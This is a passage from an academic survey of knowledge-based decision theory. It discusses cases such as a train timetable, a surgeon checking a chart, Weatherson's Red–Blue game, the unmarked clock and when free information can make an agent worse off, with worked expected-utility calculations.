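EU(train) = 0.903 × 10 − 0.097 × 90 = 0.30

The taxi is worth 5, so you should take it. The train is better only if it has more than a 0.95 probability of leaving on time, since 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5.

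But you know that the train will be on time. According to the knowledge-based theory, you may therefore delete the second column, which makes the train worth 10. Keeping the column and using P(p | K) gives the same result, because K now includes the fact that the train will be on time. Comesaña objects that this artificially inflates the probability. Your evidence left nearly a 1 in 10 chance of a late train, and you have added only a conclusion drawn from that evidence.

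The argument works even if knowledge requires a probability higher than 0.903. A defender might insist that it does, because the owner of a lottery ticket has much better evidence that it will lose and still doesn't know that it will. If the probability were 0.999 and being late had a utility of −5,000, the train would be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 5,000 = 4.99, which is still slightly worse than the taxi. As Comesaña points out, whenever you know something that your basing evidence leaves less than certain, some preferences would make it rational to act as if it were false. A defender who avoided the problem by requiring certainty for knowledge would have to deny that we know anything by induction.

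Comesaña thinks it is obvious that you should use the probability given your basing evidence. But then your decision table would still have a column for a state you know doesn't obtain, which the theory says you don't need.

### The surgeon

You may suspect that you don't really know the train will be on time. It is harder to doubt the surgeon's knowledge in a 2008 example by Jessica Brown, which Friedman discusses in *how do interests matter?* (2026). The surgeon is about to remove a patient's diseased left kidney. She has made all the usual preparations and knows that the left kidney is the one to remove. On her way into the operating room, she has a chance to check the patient's chart again, and it seems clear that she should.

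Suppose that a successful operation is worth 100, removing the wrong kidney is worth −10,000, and looking at the chart costs 0.1.

| | Left kidney is diseased | Right kidney is diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 100 | −10,000 |
| Check first | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Operating now is better than looking at the chart first only if the chance of a mistake is below about 1 in 100,000. But if the surgeon deletes the second column because she knows that the left kidney is the diseased one, operating now is better by 0.1. Given what she knows, there is no chance that she will remove the wrong kidney, so looking at the chart only wastes time.

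Woodard (2021), in *Why Double Check*, argues that people can check something they already know, and that checking can give them certainty, resilience or sensitivity to error. None of these would help the surgeon choose if her decision table had only one column.

### Practical adequacy

One way to save the theory is to say that you can lose knowledge when a mistake would have serious consequences. Friedman describes a standard pair of cases that make this plausible. On a Friday, Lois is thinking about depositing a cheque, but there is a long queue at the bank. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday a few weeks ago, so she decides to come back the next day. If it is closed, she can deposit the cheque on Monday. Hiram has the same evidence, but he will lose his house if he doesn't deposit his cheque before Monday morning. People tend to think that Lois knows the bank will be open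 on Saturday and that Hiram doesn't.

Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne call a proposition practically adequate for you if it is probable enough that it is rational for you to act as if it were true. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argue that you can't know a proposition that isn't practically adequate for you. If they are right, Comesaña notes, the train case is no longer a problem for knowledge-based decision theory. When a taxi is available and being late has a utility of −90, you need a probability of 0.95 to act as if the train will be on time, and you have only 0.903. So you don't know that it will be on time, the second column stays in your table, and you take the taxi. If being late had a utility of only −10, taking the train would have an expected utility of 0.903 × 10 − 0.097 × 10 = 8.06, and you could know that it would be on time.

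If knowledge depends on what is at stake, some odd claims are true. Comesaña's example is that you would have known the train would be on time if being on time hadn't mattered so much to you. This is odd because how much you care doesn't affect the railway or your evidence about it.

The surgeon case makes this problem worse. Suppose that, on her evidence, the probability that the left kidney is diseased is 0.999. Operating now is then worth 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 89.9. This is less than the 99.9 she would get by checking the chart first, so she doesn't know which kidney to remove. But suppose somebody takes the chart away, and her only other option is to cancel the operation, which is worth 0. It is then rational to operate, and the proposition that the left kidney is diseased becomes practically adequate for her. So taking the chart away could put her in a position to know which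 kidney to remove.

It is also unclear how much of knowledge-based decision theory this reply saves. Suppose that only the train's punctuality is in doubt. If it is practically adequate that the train will be on time, then the act that is best given this is also best on your basing evidence. If it isn't practically adequate, you don't know it, and you have to go back to your basing evidence. Either way, you do what you would have done by maximising expected utility on your basing evidence, without asking what you knew. You may still ignore any state you know doesn't obtain, but only because the 0.95 threshold, now called practical adequacy, has already helped to settle what you know.

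As with the garage bottle, we can't use P(p | K) to apply the threshold. This probability is 1 if you know that the train will be on time and 0.903 if you don't, so knowing and not knowing are both consistent with the threshold.

### The Red–Blue game

You can have reason to avoid relying on something you seem to know even when the stakes are low. Weatherson (2024), in *Interests*, shows this with a game. Someone writes one sentence on a board in red and another in blue. You pick a colour and then say whether the sentence in that colour is true or false. You win $50 if you are right and nothing if you are wrong.

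The player is Anisa, who read in a reliable history book last night that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. The red sentence is that two plus two equals four, and the blue sentence is that the battle took place in 1415. Anisa picks blue, says "true" and wins $50. Weatherson thinks her choice was irrational, because she could have misremembered the date or the book could have been wrong, and she gained nothing by taking this risk. He has no clear intuition about whether she knew the date while playing. Instead, he sorts theories by what they imply about three questions.

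| Kind of theory | Did she know the date last night? | Is it rational to bet on blue? | Does she still know the date during the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | No | | |
| Epistemicist | Yes | Yes | |
| Pragmatist | Yes | No | No |
| Orthodox | Yes | No | Yes |

Weatherson's own theory is pragmatist. He thinks most philosophers who have written about such cases are orthodox, but a supporter of knowledge-based decision theory can't be. If Anisa knows the date and the rules of the game, she can delete every state in which betting on blue loses, which makes the two bets equally good. So the supporter has to be a sceptic, accept that Anisa's choice was rational, or say that she lost her knowledge when the game began.

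The epistemicist answer isn't absurd in Anisa's case, since she did win the $50. It is much less plausible for another of Weatherson's characters, Blaise, who has read the same book. He can accept a bet that will give a baby one second of joy if the battle was in 1415 and send all of humanity to "The Bad Place" forever if it wasn't. An epistemicist could say that taking the bet shows Blaise has a bad character, but they would still have to call the bet rational.

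Weatherson argues against the orthodox view by imagining a rational person, Chamari, who turns down Blaise's bet. On the orthodox view she still knows the date, so if you ask her when the battle took place, she can say 1415. But if you ask why she refused the bet, she has to say that the battle might not have been in 1415. She ends up saying that the battle was in 1415 but might not have been, and few people think anyone can rationally say that.

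He also has an argument that applies to people who would go back to their basing evidence. Parveen glimpses her old friend Rahul across a restaurant, although she thought he was living in Italy. She recognises him without inferring that he is there from anything else, and his presence would normally be part of her evidence. Suppose that she plays the game and the blue sentence is that Rahul is in the restaurant. She should bet on the arithmetic. But if Rahul's presence is part of her evidence, it has a probability of 1, and betting on blue is just as good. An orthodox theorist therefore has to deny that it was part of her evidence, even before the game. The same argument removes almost everything else people ordinarily count as evidence, including the train's record, and leaves too little to make much probable.

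### Long odds

In Weatherson's theory, the odds at which you are in effect betting matter, not how much you could lose. Suppose you have a safe option and a risky one. If p is true, the risky option is better by G, and if p is false, it is worse by L. In simple cases like this, the risk is worth taking only if:

P(p) / (1 − P(p)) > L / G

If it isn't worth taking, you don't know p. For the train, G is 10 − 5 = 5 and L is 5 − (−90) = 95, so the odds must be better than 19 to 1. The probability of 0.903 gives odds of only about 9.3 to 1.

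A very small gain from being right has the same effect as a very large loss from being wrong. Darja can win $50 by giving the date of Franz Ferdinand's assassination, which she read in a reliable book yesterday, and she can look it up on her phone before she answers. Suppose looking it up costs her the equivalent of one cent. Compared with looking it up, answering from memory leaves her one cent better off if she is right and $49.99 worse off if she is wrong. She should look it up unless the odds that she is right are better than 4,999 to 1, so according to Weatherson she probably doesn't know the date.

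Darja is much like Brown's surgeon, and Friedman asks why the surgeon should keep her knowledge if Darja loses hers. Weatherson agrees with Brown that the surgeon knows which kidney to remove. In *Inquiry* (Weatherson 2024), he explains that you may sometimes deliberately set aside things you know, which is how double-checking can be reasonable. According to Friedman, Weatherson thinks that nobody could criticise the surgeon for relying on something that might be false, though she might have other reasons not to rely on it. Friedman replies that we could say the same about Darja and Anisa.

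Friedman also reports that Weatherson doesn't think looking at the chart maximises expected utility for the surgeon. This makes his view consistent, but then she needs some other reason to look. A hospital might reasonably require every surgeon to check, because some would otherwise make mistakes. But a surgeon working alone in a tent, with no rules to follow, should surely look too. It would be simpler for Weatherson to say that the surgeon doesn't know which kidney it is, though he would then have to reject the judgement that made Brown's example persuasive.

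Weatherson thinks that purely theoretical interests can also make you lose knowledge. If you are wondering exactly how probable it is that the train will be on time, and the answer isn't 1, you aren't in a position to know that it will be. This would make Comesaña's example hard to describe, since you would lose your knowledge as soon as you started thinking about the 0.903, even if you had no train to catch. Friedman points out that this is a different mechanism, because considering the question is enough to make you lose your knowledge, whereas Hiram loses his because of what he stands to lose.

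A further problem is which probability to use in the formula. Because of Parveen's case, Weatherson accepts that a person's evidence can depend on her interests, so being offered a bet may change her evidence. In *Evidence* (Weatherson 2024), he considers a bet that wins 1 if p is true and loses 100 if it is false. It is unclear whether p is part of your evidence, and the rest of your evidence gives p a probability of 0.9. The bet is worth 1 if p is part of your evidence and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 if it isn't.

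For simple cases, Weatherson suggests taking the average, which is −4.05. Since this is below 0, you should refuse the bet, and p isn't part of your evidence. He admits that averaging looks arbitrary by itself, so he derives it from a game between you and an imaginary interpreter, who decides what your evidence is and tries to make your choice count as rational. This game has two stable outcomes. Either p is part of your evidence and you bet, or it isn't and you refuse. Weatherson adapts a result from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme to argue that players who are slightly unsure of the payoffs will reach the less risky outcome.

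This wouldn't help someone who thinks everything you know is evidence. For the train, the average of 0.30 and 10 is 5.15, just above the taxi's 5. Under the rule, you would therefore take the train, and the probability you needed would fall from 0.95 to 0.90. Weatherson doesn't count everything you know as evidence, so he can say that averaging doesn't apply to something you have inferred.

### Which risks to ignore

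Making knowledge depend on your choices can also leave you knowing too little. Hawthorne and Stanley had criticised a test for knowledge that you could pass for each of two laws but fail for both together. Adam Zweber, and separately Anderson and Hawthorne, found a case where the opposite happens. Weatherson presents it using Frankie Lee and his ten-dollar notes.

Suppose that all the notes are paper, that each has a 0.99 probability of being genuine, and that a genuine note is worth 10 and a counterfeit 0. Each note then has an expected utility of 9.9, so Frankie Lee is indifferent between them. Given that the third note is genuine, it is worth 10 and he would prefer it to the others. Since this proposition would change his preferences, he doesn't know it, and the same is true for every other note. But given that all the notes are genuine, he would still be indifferent between them. So the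 test allows him to know that all the notes are genuine without knowing that any particular note is.

Weatherson has two responses. The first is that for Frankie Lee to know something, taking it as given must leave both his answer and his reasoning unchanged. Frankie Lee is indifferent because he has compared some risks and found them equal. If he took it as given that all the notes were genuine, he would have no risks to compare. So he doesn't know that they are all genuine either. This makes the theory consistent, but it means he knows very little about the money in front of him.

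The second response is to change decision theory so that people may ignore some tiny risks, as David did with the chickpeas. David rightly ignores the chance that a can has gone bad, so learning that a particular can was safe wouldn't change how he chose. His choice therefore doesn't stop him from knowing that the can is safe. In the same way, Frankie Lee can usually know that his notes are genuine.

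Before David opens a carton of eggs, though, he doesn't know that none of them are cracked. The eggs cost the same as the chickpeas, so the stakes are no higher, but he can easily check them. Weatherson thinks David wouldn't know even if cracked eggs became much rarer, as long as checking stayed this easy.

On Weatherson's view, David doesn't have to calculate which risks to ignore. He only needs habits that match the best way of choosing for someone with his limitations, whether or not he knows that they do. Calculating could itself take a lot of effort, since David would have to decide whether it was worth thinking about the cans, then whether it was worth deciding that, and so on. The economist John Conlisk discussed this regress in 1996.

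This version of the theory differs from a threshold view in more than name, because it often allows David to take a can that doesn't have the highest expected utility and lets him use what he knows without first working out how probable it is. He may still ignore any state he knows doesn't obtain. But a theorist who wants to say which habits are good has to ask how often cans go bad and eggs crack, and she can't answer by assuming everything David knows. In the train case, the theory gives the same verdict as practical adequacy, because the risk of being late is too big to ignore.

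### More knowledge for higher stakes

Moritz Schulz accepts that the surgeon knows which kidney to remove. In 2017 he proposed that higher stakes call for higher-order knowledge. Knowing something is enough when little is at stake, but as the stakes rise you may also have to know that you know it, or know that you know that you know it.

We can model this with knowledge sets. Let K₂(w) be the set of states compatible with everything you know that you know. To find it, we put together the knowledge sets of all the states in K(w):

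K₂(w) = the union of K(w′) for every w′ in K(w)

Suppose there are three states. In the first, nothing goes wrong and the train is on time. In the second, it is on time only because someone fixes a signal at the last minute, so you don't know that it will be on time. In the third, it is late. Their probabilities are 0.7, 0.203 and 0.097. If you are in the first state and can rule out only the third, K contains the first two states and the train is worth 10. But for all you know, you are in the second state, where you couldn't rule out a late train. K₂ therefore contains all three states, the probability that the train is on time is again 0.903, and you should take the taxi.

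This theory gives up the rule that you may ignore whatever you know to be false. Your decision table includes the late train again, even though you know that the train will be on time. But the extra requirement is more knowledge, so the theory doesn't just rename a probability threshold. It also avoids the odd claims about caring and knowing, because taking the chart away changes how much knowledge the surgeon needs but not what she knows.

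It is less clear that she lacks the knowledge she needs. She examined the patient and could explain how she knows which kidney it is, so she may well know that she knows. Schulz could then require another level of knowledge, but he needs a way to decide how many levels a given risk requires without just adding levels until he gets the answer we want.

Weatherson raises a similar difficulty for any attempt to explain Anisa's mistake by requiring something stronger than knowledge. In normal versions of the story, she knows that she knows the date of the battle. If the standard is so high that she doesn't meet it for the date, she won't meet it for the rules of the game either, because quiz shows sometimes break their promises and players sometimes misunderstand the rules. So she wouldn't know, by that standard, that betting on the arithmetic will win $50.

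This second point isn't a problem if higher-order knowledge only determines which states belong in the table. Suppose there is a 0.99 probability that the show pays as promised and, independently, a 0.999 probability that the date is right. Betting on red is then worth 0.99 × $50 = $49.50, and betting on blue about $49.45. Doubts about the rules lower both values, but red is still better.

The small prize is a bigger problem for Schulz. With only $50 at stake, ordinary knowledge should be enough, and Anisa has ordinary knowledge of both sentences, so his theory gives her no reason to prefer red. If he made the standard depend on the odds instead of the stakes, he could explain why she should prefer red, but Darja would need higher-order knowledge to answer a quiz question without looking at her phone.

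In 2021 Schulz proposed a more flexible norm, on which both belief and knowledge come in degrees of strength. You may rely on something when the stakes are at level n if and only if you know it by a standard of level n. The surgeon can know which kidney to remove by a standard high enough for telling a student about the case, but not for making the first cut. This norm fits how people talk about her and no longer depends on whether she knows that she knows.

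Like the 2017 proposal, it requires you to keep some states that you know don't obtain. If knowledge is stronger just when what you know is more probable on your basing evidence, then the standard for taking the train is just a probability threshold of 0.95. Strength could instead depend on how easily you might have been wrong. But then Schulz would have to explain why the standard should rise at the same rate as the disutility of being late, since otherwise you will sometimes meet the standard for taking the train when the taxi has the higher expected utility.

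## Not knowing how much one knows

When the blinds are down, Ragnar doesn't know whether it is raining, but he knows that he doesn't know. He satisfies negative introspection, which means that whenever he doesn't know something, he knows that he doesn't know it. You don't satisfy it in the mixed case, because you can't tell that you don't know about the garage bottle.

Under knowledge-based decision theory, not knowing how much you know can leave you unable to identify the right choice. It can also mean that learning something makes you worse off, even if you give up nothing to learn it.

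### Partitions

Ragnar's knowledge sets form a partition, meaning they divide the states into groups that don't overlap. He has two groups, {dry} and {rain}, when he can see the street clearly, and only one, {dry, rain}, when the blinds are down. Economists usually assume that knowledge forms a partition, as do many computer scientists when they model what a program knows.

Because K(w) always contains w, negative introspection holds in every state if and only if the knowledge sets form a partition. To see why a partition is enough, suppose you are in w and don't know p. Every state you can't rule out is in the same cell of the partition as w, so your knowledge set is the same in all of them. You therefore don't know p in any of them, which means you know that you don't know p.

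In the two-bottle example, K(good) is {good} and K(mixed) is {good, mixed}. These sets overlap without being the same, so they don't form a partition. You can rule out the mixed case when you are in the good case, but not the reverse. If the sets had to form a partition, both would be {good, mixed}, and the theory would give the same advice in each case. So Dutant's argument against the theory works only if negative introspection fails.

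Das (2023) argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that such failures are hard to avoid. Suppose you can learn that a wall is red by looking at it. A white wall under a red light could look exactly the same, and you might not suspect that anything was wrong. In that case you wouldn't have learned that the wall was red, but you couldn't rule out that you had. Anyone who thinks our evidence includes facts about the outside world must therefore accept either that evidence can be false or that negative introspection sometimes fails. Knowledge can't be false, so negative introspection must sometimes fail for knowledge.

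Economists have studied the same structure as a kind of mistake. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (2021, first circulated in 1989), Geanakoplos imagines that a disintegrating ozone layer would emit gamma rays. Scientists who detected the rays would conclude that the layer was disintegrating. But if there were no rays, they might not notice the absence and so remain unsure about the layer. A perfect reasoner would infer from the absence of rays that the layer was intact.

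No such reasoning would help you in the mixed case, because nothing seems to you to be missing.

### The unmarked clock

Negative introspection can fail even if nothing has misled you. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson, 2013) describes looking from a distance at a clock with one hand and no markings. Suppose the hand has 60 possible positions and you can only tell where it is to within one position. Then K(w) = {w − 1, w, w + 1}. If the hand is at 20, you know that it is at 19, 20 or 21. The table shows what you would know about this claim if the hand were slightly further round.

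| Position of the hand | Knowledge set | Do you know it is between 19 and 21? | Probability that it is, given what you know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | {17, 18, 19} | No | 1/3 |
| 19 | {18, 19, 20} | No | 2/3 |
| 20 | {19, 20, 21} | Yes | 1 |
| 21 | {20, 21, 22} | No | 2/3 |
| 22 | {21, 22, 23} | No | 1/3 |

You know that the hand is between 19 and 21 only if it is at 20. But when it is at 20, for all you know, it could be at 19 or 21 instead. If every position was equally likely before you looked, the probability that you know the hand is between 19 and 21, given everything you know, is only 1/3.

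You can know something even when it is improbable, on your evidence, that you know it. Williamson calls this improbable knowing, and his example is a clock with one hand and an unmarked dial. If you can only tell where the hand is to within h positions, you know that it is somewhere in a range of 2h + 1 positions centred on its actual position. You would know this only if the hand were at the centre of that range, so if the positions are equally likely, the probability that you know it is 1/(2h + 1), which is 1/11 when h is 5. Dividing the dial into smaller steps raises h, because your eyesight stays the same, so the probability can get as close to 0 as you like.

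Negative introspection also fails for the clock. When the hand is at 20, you don't know that it is between 18 and 20. But for all you know, it is at 19, and if it were, you would know that it is in that range. Positive introspection, the principle that if you know something, you know that you know it, holds for the two bottles but fails for the clock.

Making the standard for knowledge stricter wouldn't help, because you would then know less about the hand, and h would increase. Distinguishing evidence from knowledge doesn't help either, since your evidence about the hand is also inexact. Williamson argues that even if you aren't sure how inexact your eyesight is, the probability that you know would still not be much above a half.

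*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that the argument needs non-standard assumptions about errors in observation. Some descriptions of the clock do make the puzzle disappear. Suppose the hand seems to be at 20, and you know that your eyes are never wrong by more than one position. Then you know that the hand is at 19, 20 or 21, whichever of the three it is actually at. Each apparent position has one knowledge set, and these sets form a partition.

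But ordinary eyesight has no such strict limit. Williamson adds apparent positions to his model and assumes that any size of error is possible. If you could never rule out any error, looking at the clock would tell you nothing about the hand's position. So he lets what you know depend on how far the hand is from where it seems to be. If it seems to be at 20 and is at 20, you know that it is between 19 and 21. If it seems to be at 20 but is at 23, you know only that it is between 16 and 24. So when the hand is at 23 you can't rule out that it is at 20, but when it is at 20 you can rule out that it is at 23, as with the bottles. The model also still gives the probability of 1/3 when the hand is where it seems to be.

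A critic could still doubt Williamson's exact formula. But if people can learn from a source that occasionally misleads them, what they know must depend on whether the source is misleading them at the time.

### Rules you can't always follow

In *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized* (2008), Williamson argues against the search for rules, including rules for choosing, that you can always follow by checking your own condition. He defines operational epistemology, roughly, as the search for rules for thinking such that you are always in a position, in principle, to know whether you are complying with them. He argues that only trivial rules meet this condition.

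The clock gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose a rule requires you to do something when the hand is in some positions but not in others. Somewhere on the dial, a position where the rule applies must be next to one where it doesn't. When the hand is in the first position, you can't rule out the second, so you don't know that the rule applies. Every rule has this problem unless it applies at all positions or at none.

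Experiences can change gradually too, so the same problem can arise for a rule that depends on how things seem to you instead of where the hand is. Williamson's example in *Knowledge and Its Limits* is a person who feels cold at dawn and warms up very slowly until noon. At some point she stops feeling cold, but just before then she can't tell that she still feels cold. Srinivasan defends a version of this argument in *The Fragile Estate* (2013) and treats the dispute as largely empirical.

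Using probabilities instead of knowledge doesn't solve the problem, because you can be wrong about what is probable given what you know. Suppose you can take a bet that wins 1 if the hand is between 19 and 21 and loses 3 if it isn't. When the hand is at 20, you are certain to win, so the bet has an expected utility of 1. If the hand were at 19 or 21, its expected utility would be 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3. So when the hand is at 20 you should take the bet, but the probability that you should take it, given everything you know, is only 1/3.

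Williamson accepts this sort of result. In his example, it is rational for Hamlet to do something if and only if he knows a certain fact. Hamlet does know it, although his evidence makes it almost certain that he doesn't know it. Williamson thinks it is rational for Hamlet to act, and that if Hamlet doesn't act, he has a good excuse but not a justification. Hamlet is in a bad predicament, but Williamson sees no reason to expect a theory to show that rational people never get into one.

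This helps to answer Cohen and Comesaña's complaint that nobody could follow a policy of believing only what they know. If every worthwhile rule is one that you sometimes can't tell whether you are following, their own theory will have the same problem, though perhaps much less often. Someone who goes by how cold she feels will be unsure what to do only when she barely feels cold, and not much usually depends on that. But in the mixed case, which isn't borderline, you could think about the garage for an hour without realising that you didn't know about the bottle, and in the desert version your life might depend on it. Williamson's argument shows that no useful theory can guide you perfectly, but some theories can still guide you better than others.

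### When free information makes you worse off

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good argued that it always makes sense to gather free evidence before you choose. If your knowledge sets form a partition and you conditionalise on what you learn, looking first can't lower your expected utility. In each set, you choose an act that is at least as good for that set as the one you would have chosen without looking, so your expected utility averaged over all the sets is at least as high.

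This reasoning can fail if the sets overlap. Suppose there is a bottle in the basement and another in the garage, and your partner may have replaced the water in one of them with petrol. There are three equally likely states:

- In state 1, there is water in the basement and petrol in the garage.
- In state 2, there is water in both places.
- In state 3, there is petrol in the basement and water in the garage.

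You can take a bet that wins 1 if both bottles contain water and loses 0.9 otherwise. Its expected utility is 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 0.9, or about −0.27, so you should refuse.

Now suppose you can glance at both bottles for free before deciding. If a bottle contains water, you come to know that it does, but petrol looks just like water to you. So in state 1 you know about the basement and can rule out state 3, but you can't rule out state 2.

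| Actual state | Knowledge set | Expected utility of the bet after looking | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05 | −0.9 |
| 2 | {2} | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | {2, 3} | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05 | −0.9 |

If you look, then under knowledge-based decision theory you should take the bet in every state, so you expect to lose 0.27. If you don't look, you will refuse the bet and lose nothing. You can work this out beforehand, so it would be worth paying up to 0.27 to avoid looking.

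The trouble arises because state 2, the only state in which you win, belongs to all three knowledge sets, so the chance of winning counts in favour of the bet in all three calculations. If your knowledge sets were {1} and {2, 3} instead, you would refuse in state 1 and accept in the other two, for an expected utility of (1 − 0.9)/3, or about 0.03.

The problem also arises when deception is much rarer than in the bottle example, where your partner swaps the bottles so often that you might doubt a glance could teach you anything about them. In another of Das's examples, you are going to look at a wall and smell it. The probability that it is red and made of sandalwood is 0.99. There is a 0.005 probability that it is sandalwood but only looks red, and a 0.005 probability that it is red but only smells of sandalwood. If it is both red and sandalwood, you will come to know this. If it isn't, your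 probability that it is both will still rise, to about 0.995.

Consider a bet that wins 1 if the wall is both and loses 150 if it isn't. Before you examine the wall, the bet's expected utility is 0.99 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51. After you examine it, the expected utility is about 0.24 in either of the misleading states and 1 in the other state, so you will take the bet whatever happens.

### Which failures do harm

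Geanakoplos used the same three-state structure in an example with slightly different numbers. He also proved when more information can't hurt, in the sense that you never expect to do worse with it than with the information in some coarser partition. For a finite number of states, there are three conditions:

- K(w) always contains w.
- Positive introspection holds, which means that if w′ is in K(w), then K(w′) is a subset of K(w).
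- The knowledge sets are nested, which means that if two of them overlap, one contains the other.

If a set of states fails any of these conditions, more information makes the agent worse off for some choice and some prior.

The original mixed case passes all three, because {good} is a subset of {good, mixed}. In this case, the failure of negative introspection doesn't make information harmful. But if either bottle could be the misleading one, the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3} overlap and neither contains the other.

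The clock fails two of the conditions, and information about it can also be harmful. Suppose a bet wins 1 if the hand is at 18 or 21, loses 0.4 at 19 or 20, loses 1.1 at 17 or 22, and pays nothing anywhere else. You should refuse the bet if you haven't looked at the clock. After you look, the bet has positive expected utility only when the hand is at 19 or 20, where you would lose 0.4.

Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* gives a different reason for objecting to these structures. If you want to believe that your colleagues like you, you might talk only to the people most likely to be kind, expecting their answers to support that belief. Salow thinks this won't work, because you know how you chose them. Similarly, a juror who knows that the prosecution presents only incriminating facts should be unmoved if those facts are no worse than she expected.

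Salow holds that you can't knowingly bias an inquiry, meaning that you can't expect it on average to raise the probability of the answer you want. He excludes tricks such as planning to forget something. But looking at the two bottles would be biased in this way, because it would raise the probability that they both contain water from 1/3 to either 1/2 or 1. He concludes that your evidence must always settle what is and isn't part of it, which would rule out the overlapping sets.

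His conclusion is stronger than is needed to protect your choices. If the probability of an empty garage is 0.02, the original mixed case is also biased by his definition, because the probability that the garage bottle is there starts at 0.98 but will average 0.9996 (1 in the Good case and 0.98 in the mixed case). Yet by Geanakoplos's theorem, this information can never make you expect to do worse. So you could reasonably object to the three-state example without requiring a partition.

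### Changing the evidence or the updating

Das presents the problem as a conflict between three claims: that evidence can include facts about the outside world, that you should update by conditionalising, and that it is always rational to gather and use free evidence. He thinks the conflict makes the third harder to defend. He also cites earlier work, including papers by Ahmed and Salow (2019) and Kevin Dorst (2020), which shows that Good's argument depends on substantial assumptions.

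Allowing false evidence makes things worse. Suppose your evidence in the original mixed case includes the claim that there is a bottle in the garage. A bet that wins 1 if the bottle is there and loses 60 if it isn't has an expected utility of 0.98 − 0.02 × 60 = −0.22 before you get this evidence and 1 afterwards, whether or not the garage is empty. If you conditionalised on what you knew instead, you would take the bet in the Good case but still refuse it in the mixed case. Dutant's theory faces the same difficulty as Comesaña's, because your knowledge supports the claim about the garage in both cases. This is a point in favour of the original knowledge-based theory.

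Salow (2017), in *Elusive Externalism*, suggests that people's evidence might sometimes fail to settle what it includes, but that a rational person can never suspect this of her own evidence. If so, before looking at the bottles, you would have to be certain that you would not end up in state 1 or state 3 with the knowledge sets in the table, which removes the harmful choice. But you know that your partner sometimes swaps bottles and that you can't tell petrol from water, so it is hard to see why you should be certain of this. Salow recognises the difficulty and thinks he can answer it.

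Another approach is to change what counts as knowledge. *Uncertainty About Evidence* (Bjorndahl and Özgün 2019) distinguishes what your evidence entails from what you know it entails. In its version of the clock, your evidence might entail that the minute hand is between 7.5 and 22.5 minutes past the hour. But you know only what follows from every possible interpretation of the evidence, which is that the hand is somewhere in the right half of the dial. On this definition, knowledge satisfies negative introspection again.

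In the bottle example, their definition gives you the knowledge set {1, 2, 3} in every state, so you refuse the bet. It also gives you the same two-column table in Dutant's Good and mixed cases. But you would no longer know there was a bottle in the garage, even when there was one. You would have to consider many possibilities that you ordinarily ignore, just as you would if you limited your evidence to what you seem to remember.

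You could also keep the knowledge sets and change how you respond to them. *Updating for Externalists* develops a theory of learning for people whose evidence doesn't always settle what it includes, using the example of a clock with four positions. One simple rule would be to conditionalise on the fact that you have the knowledge set you do. Your set is {1, 2} only in state 1, so in that state you would become certain that there was petrol in the garage and refuse the bet. The rule would give the best possible results, but you can't follow it, because in state 1 you can't tell whether your knowledge set is {1, 2} or {2}.

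A more practical rule is to decide before you look, and to consider only plans you could carry out. If the three states will seem the same to you, you can plan to take the bet in all of them or in none, and you should choose none. But then in state 2 you would refuse a bet you knew you would win. A supporter of the knowledge-based theory could say that it is rational both to make this plan and to break it in state 2. But in the other two states it will seem to you that you are in state 2, so if you are willing to break the plan in state 2, you will break it in every state and can again expect to lose 0.27.

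## Knowing only probabilities

You often have to act without knowing what will happen, and sometimes the most you know is roughly how likely it is. *Partial Reliance* (Schulz 2022) reports that Stephen Schiffer used this in 2007 to object to knowledge norms for action. You can be completely justified in taking an umbrella when you only believe to degree 0.4 that it will rain. You don't know that it will rain, so you don't seem to be acting on knowledge.

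If you choose by evidential probability, you don't need to know whether it will rain, because the probability of rain given everything you know can still be 0.4. But you may not know that it is 0.4, since you can be wrong about what is probable given what you know, as with the unmarked clock. It would be odd if you needed knowledge to delete a column from your decision table but could weight the other columns with numbers you didn't know.

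Hawthorne and Stanley think that a rational person in Schiffer's example acts on her knowledge that there is a 40% chance of rain. But, as Schiffer noted, she might not have the concept of a probability, and then she couldn't have beliefs about probabilities. Sarah Moss instead holds that a credence can itself be knowledge.

### Credences as knowledge

Philosophers usually treat a credence of 0.51 in rain as a partial attitude to an ordinary proposition, that it will rain. Moss treats it as a full belief with a new kind of content. We can write this content as the set of all probability functions that make rain 51% likely:

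{P : P(rain) = 0.51}

Contents can also be less precise. If you believe that rain is more likely than not, the content of your belief is {P : P(rain) > 0.5}. Moss wants probabilistic contents to replace ordinary propositions as the things we believe, assert and know, as Easwaran (2018) explains in *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a review of her book.

In *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, Pettigrew (2017) uses a coin to show how a credence can fall short of knowledge. You know that the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, so your credence in heads is 0.6. Your friend's credence is also 0.6, but it is based on the credence of Sarah, who is usually an expert on biased coins. This time, Sarah made up the number without looking at the coin. Your friend's credence is justified and happens to be right, but only yours is knowledge.

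Moss proposes two norms for action. The first is that your credences can give you a reason for a choice only if they are knowledge. The second is that you may choose an option if and only if it would be permissible for someone whose opinions were exactly as precise as the strongest probabilistic content you know. If you know that rain is exactly 51% likely, you can calculate expected utilities as usual, but if you know only that it is more likely than not, you need one of the several decision theories for imprecise probabilities.

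In a theory based on P(p | K), you learn something by ruling states out, but learning that rain is more likely than not doesn't rule out rain or dry weather. So you have to conditionalise the prior on some ordinary fact that you learned, such as what the forecaster said. In Moss's framework, you can directly discard every probability function that gives rain a probability of 50% or less. The framework can treat ordinary knowledge as a special case, since knowing that it is dry leaves only the functions that give dry weather a probability of 1.

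The other addition is that, under Moss's norm, a probability can determine what you should do only if you know it. This is stricter than using a single prior, where P(rain | K) is always a single number that determines what you should do even if you have no idea what it is.

It is less clear what makes probabilistic knowledge true. Schulz sees this as a problem for Moss, because a set of probability functions doesn't describe the world the way an ordinary proposition does. One option is to judge whether a credence is true by comparing it with the evidential probability. But thin evidence may support only a range, such as 0.46 to 0.56. A credence of exactly 0.51 is then more precise than the truth, so it isn't knowledge.

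### Is the standard too high?

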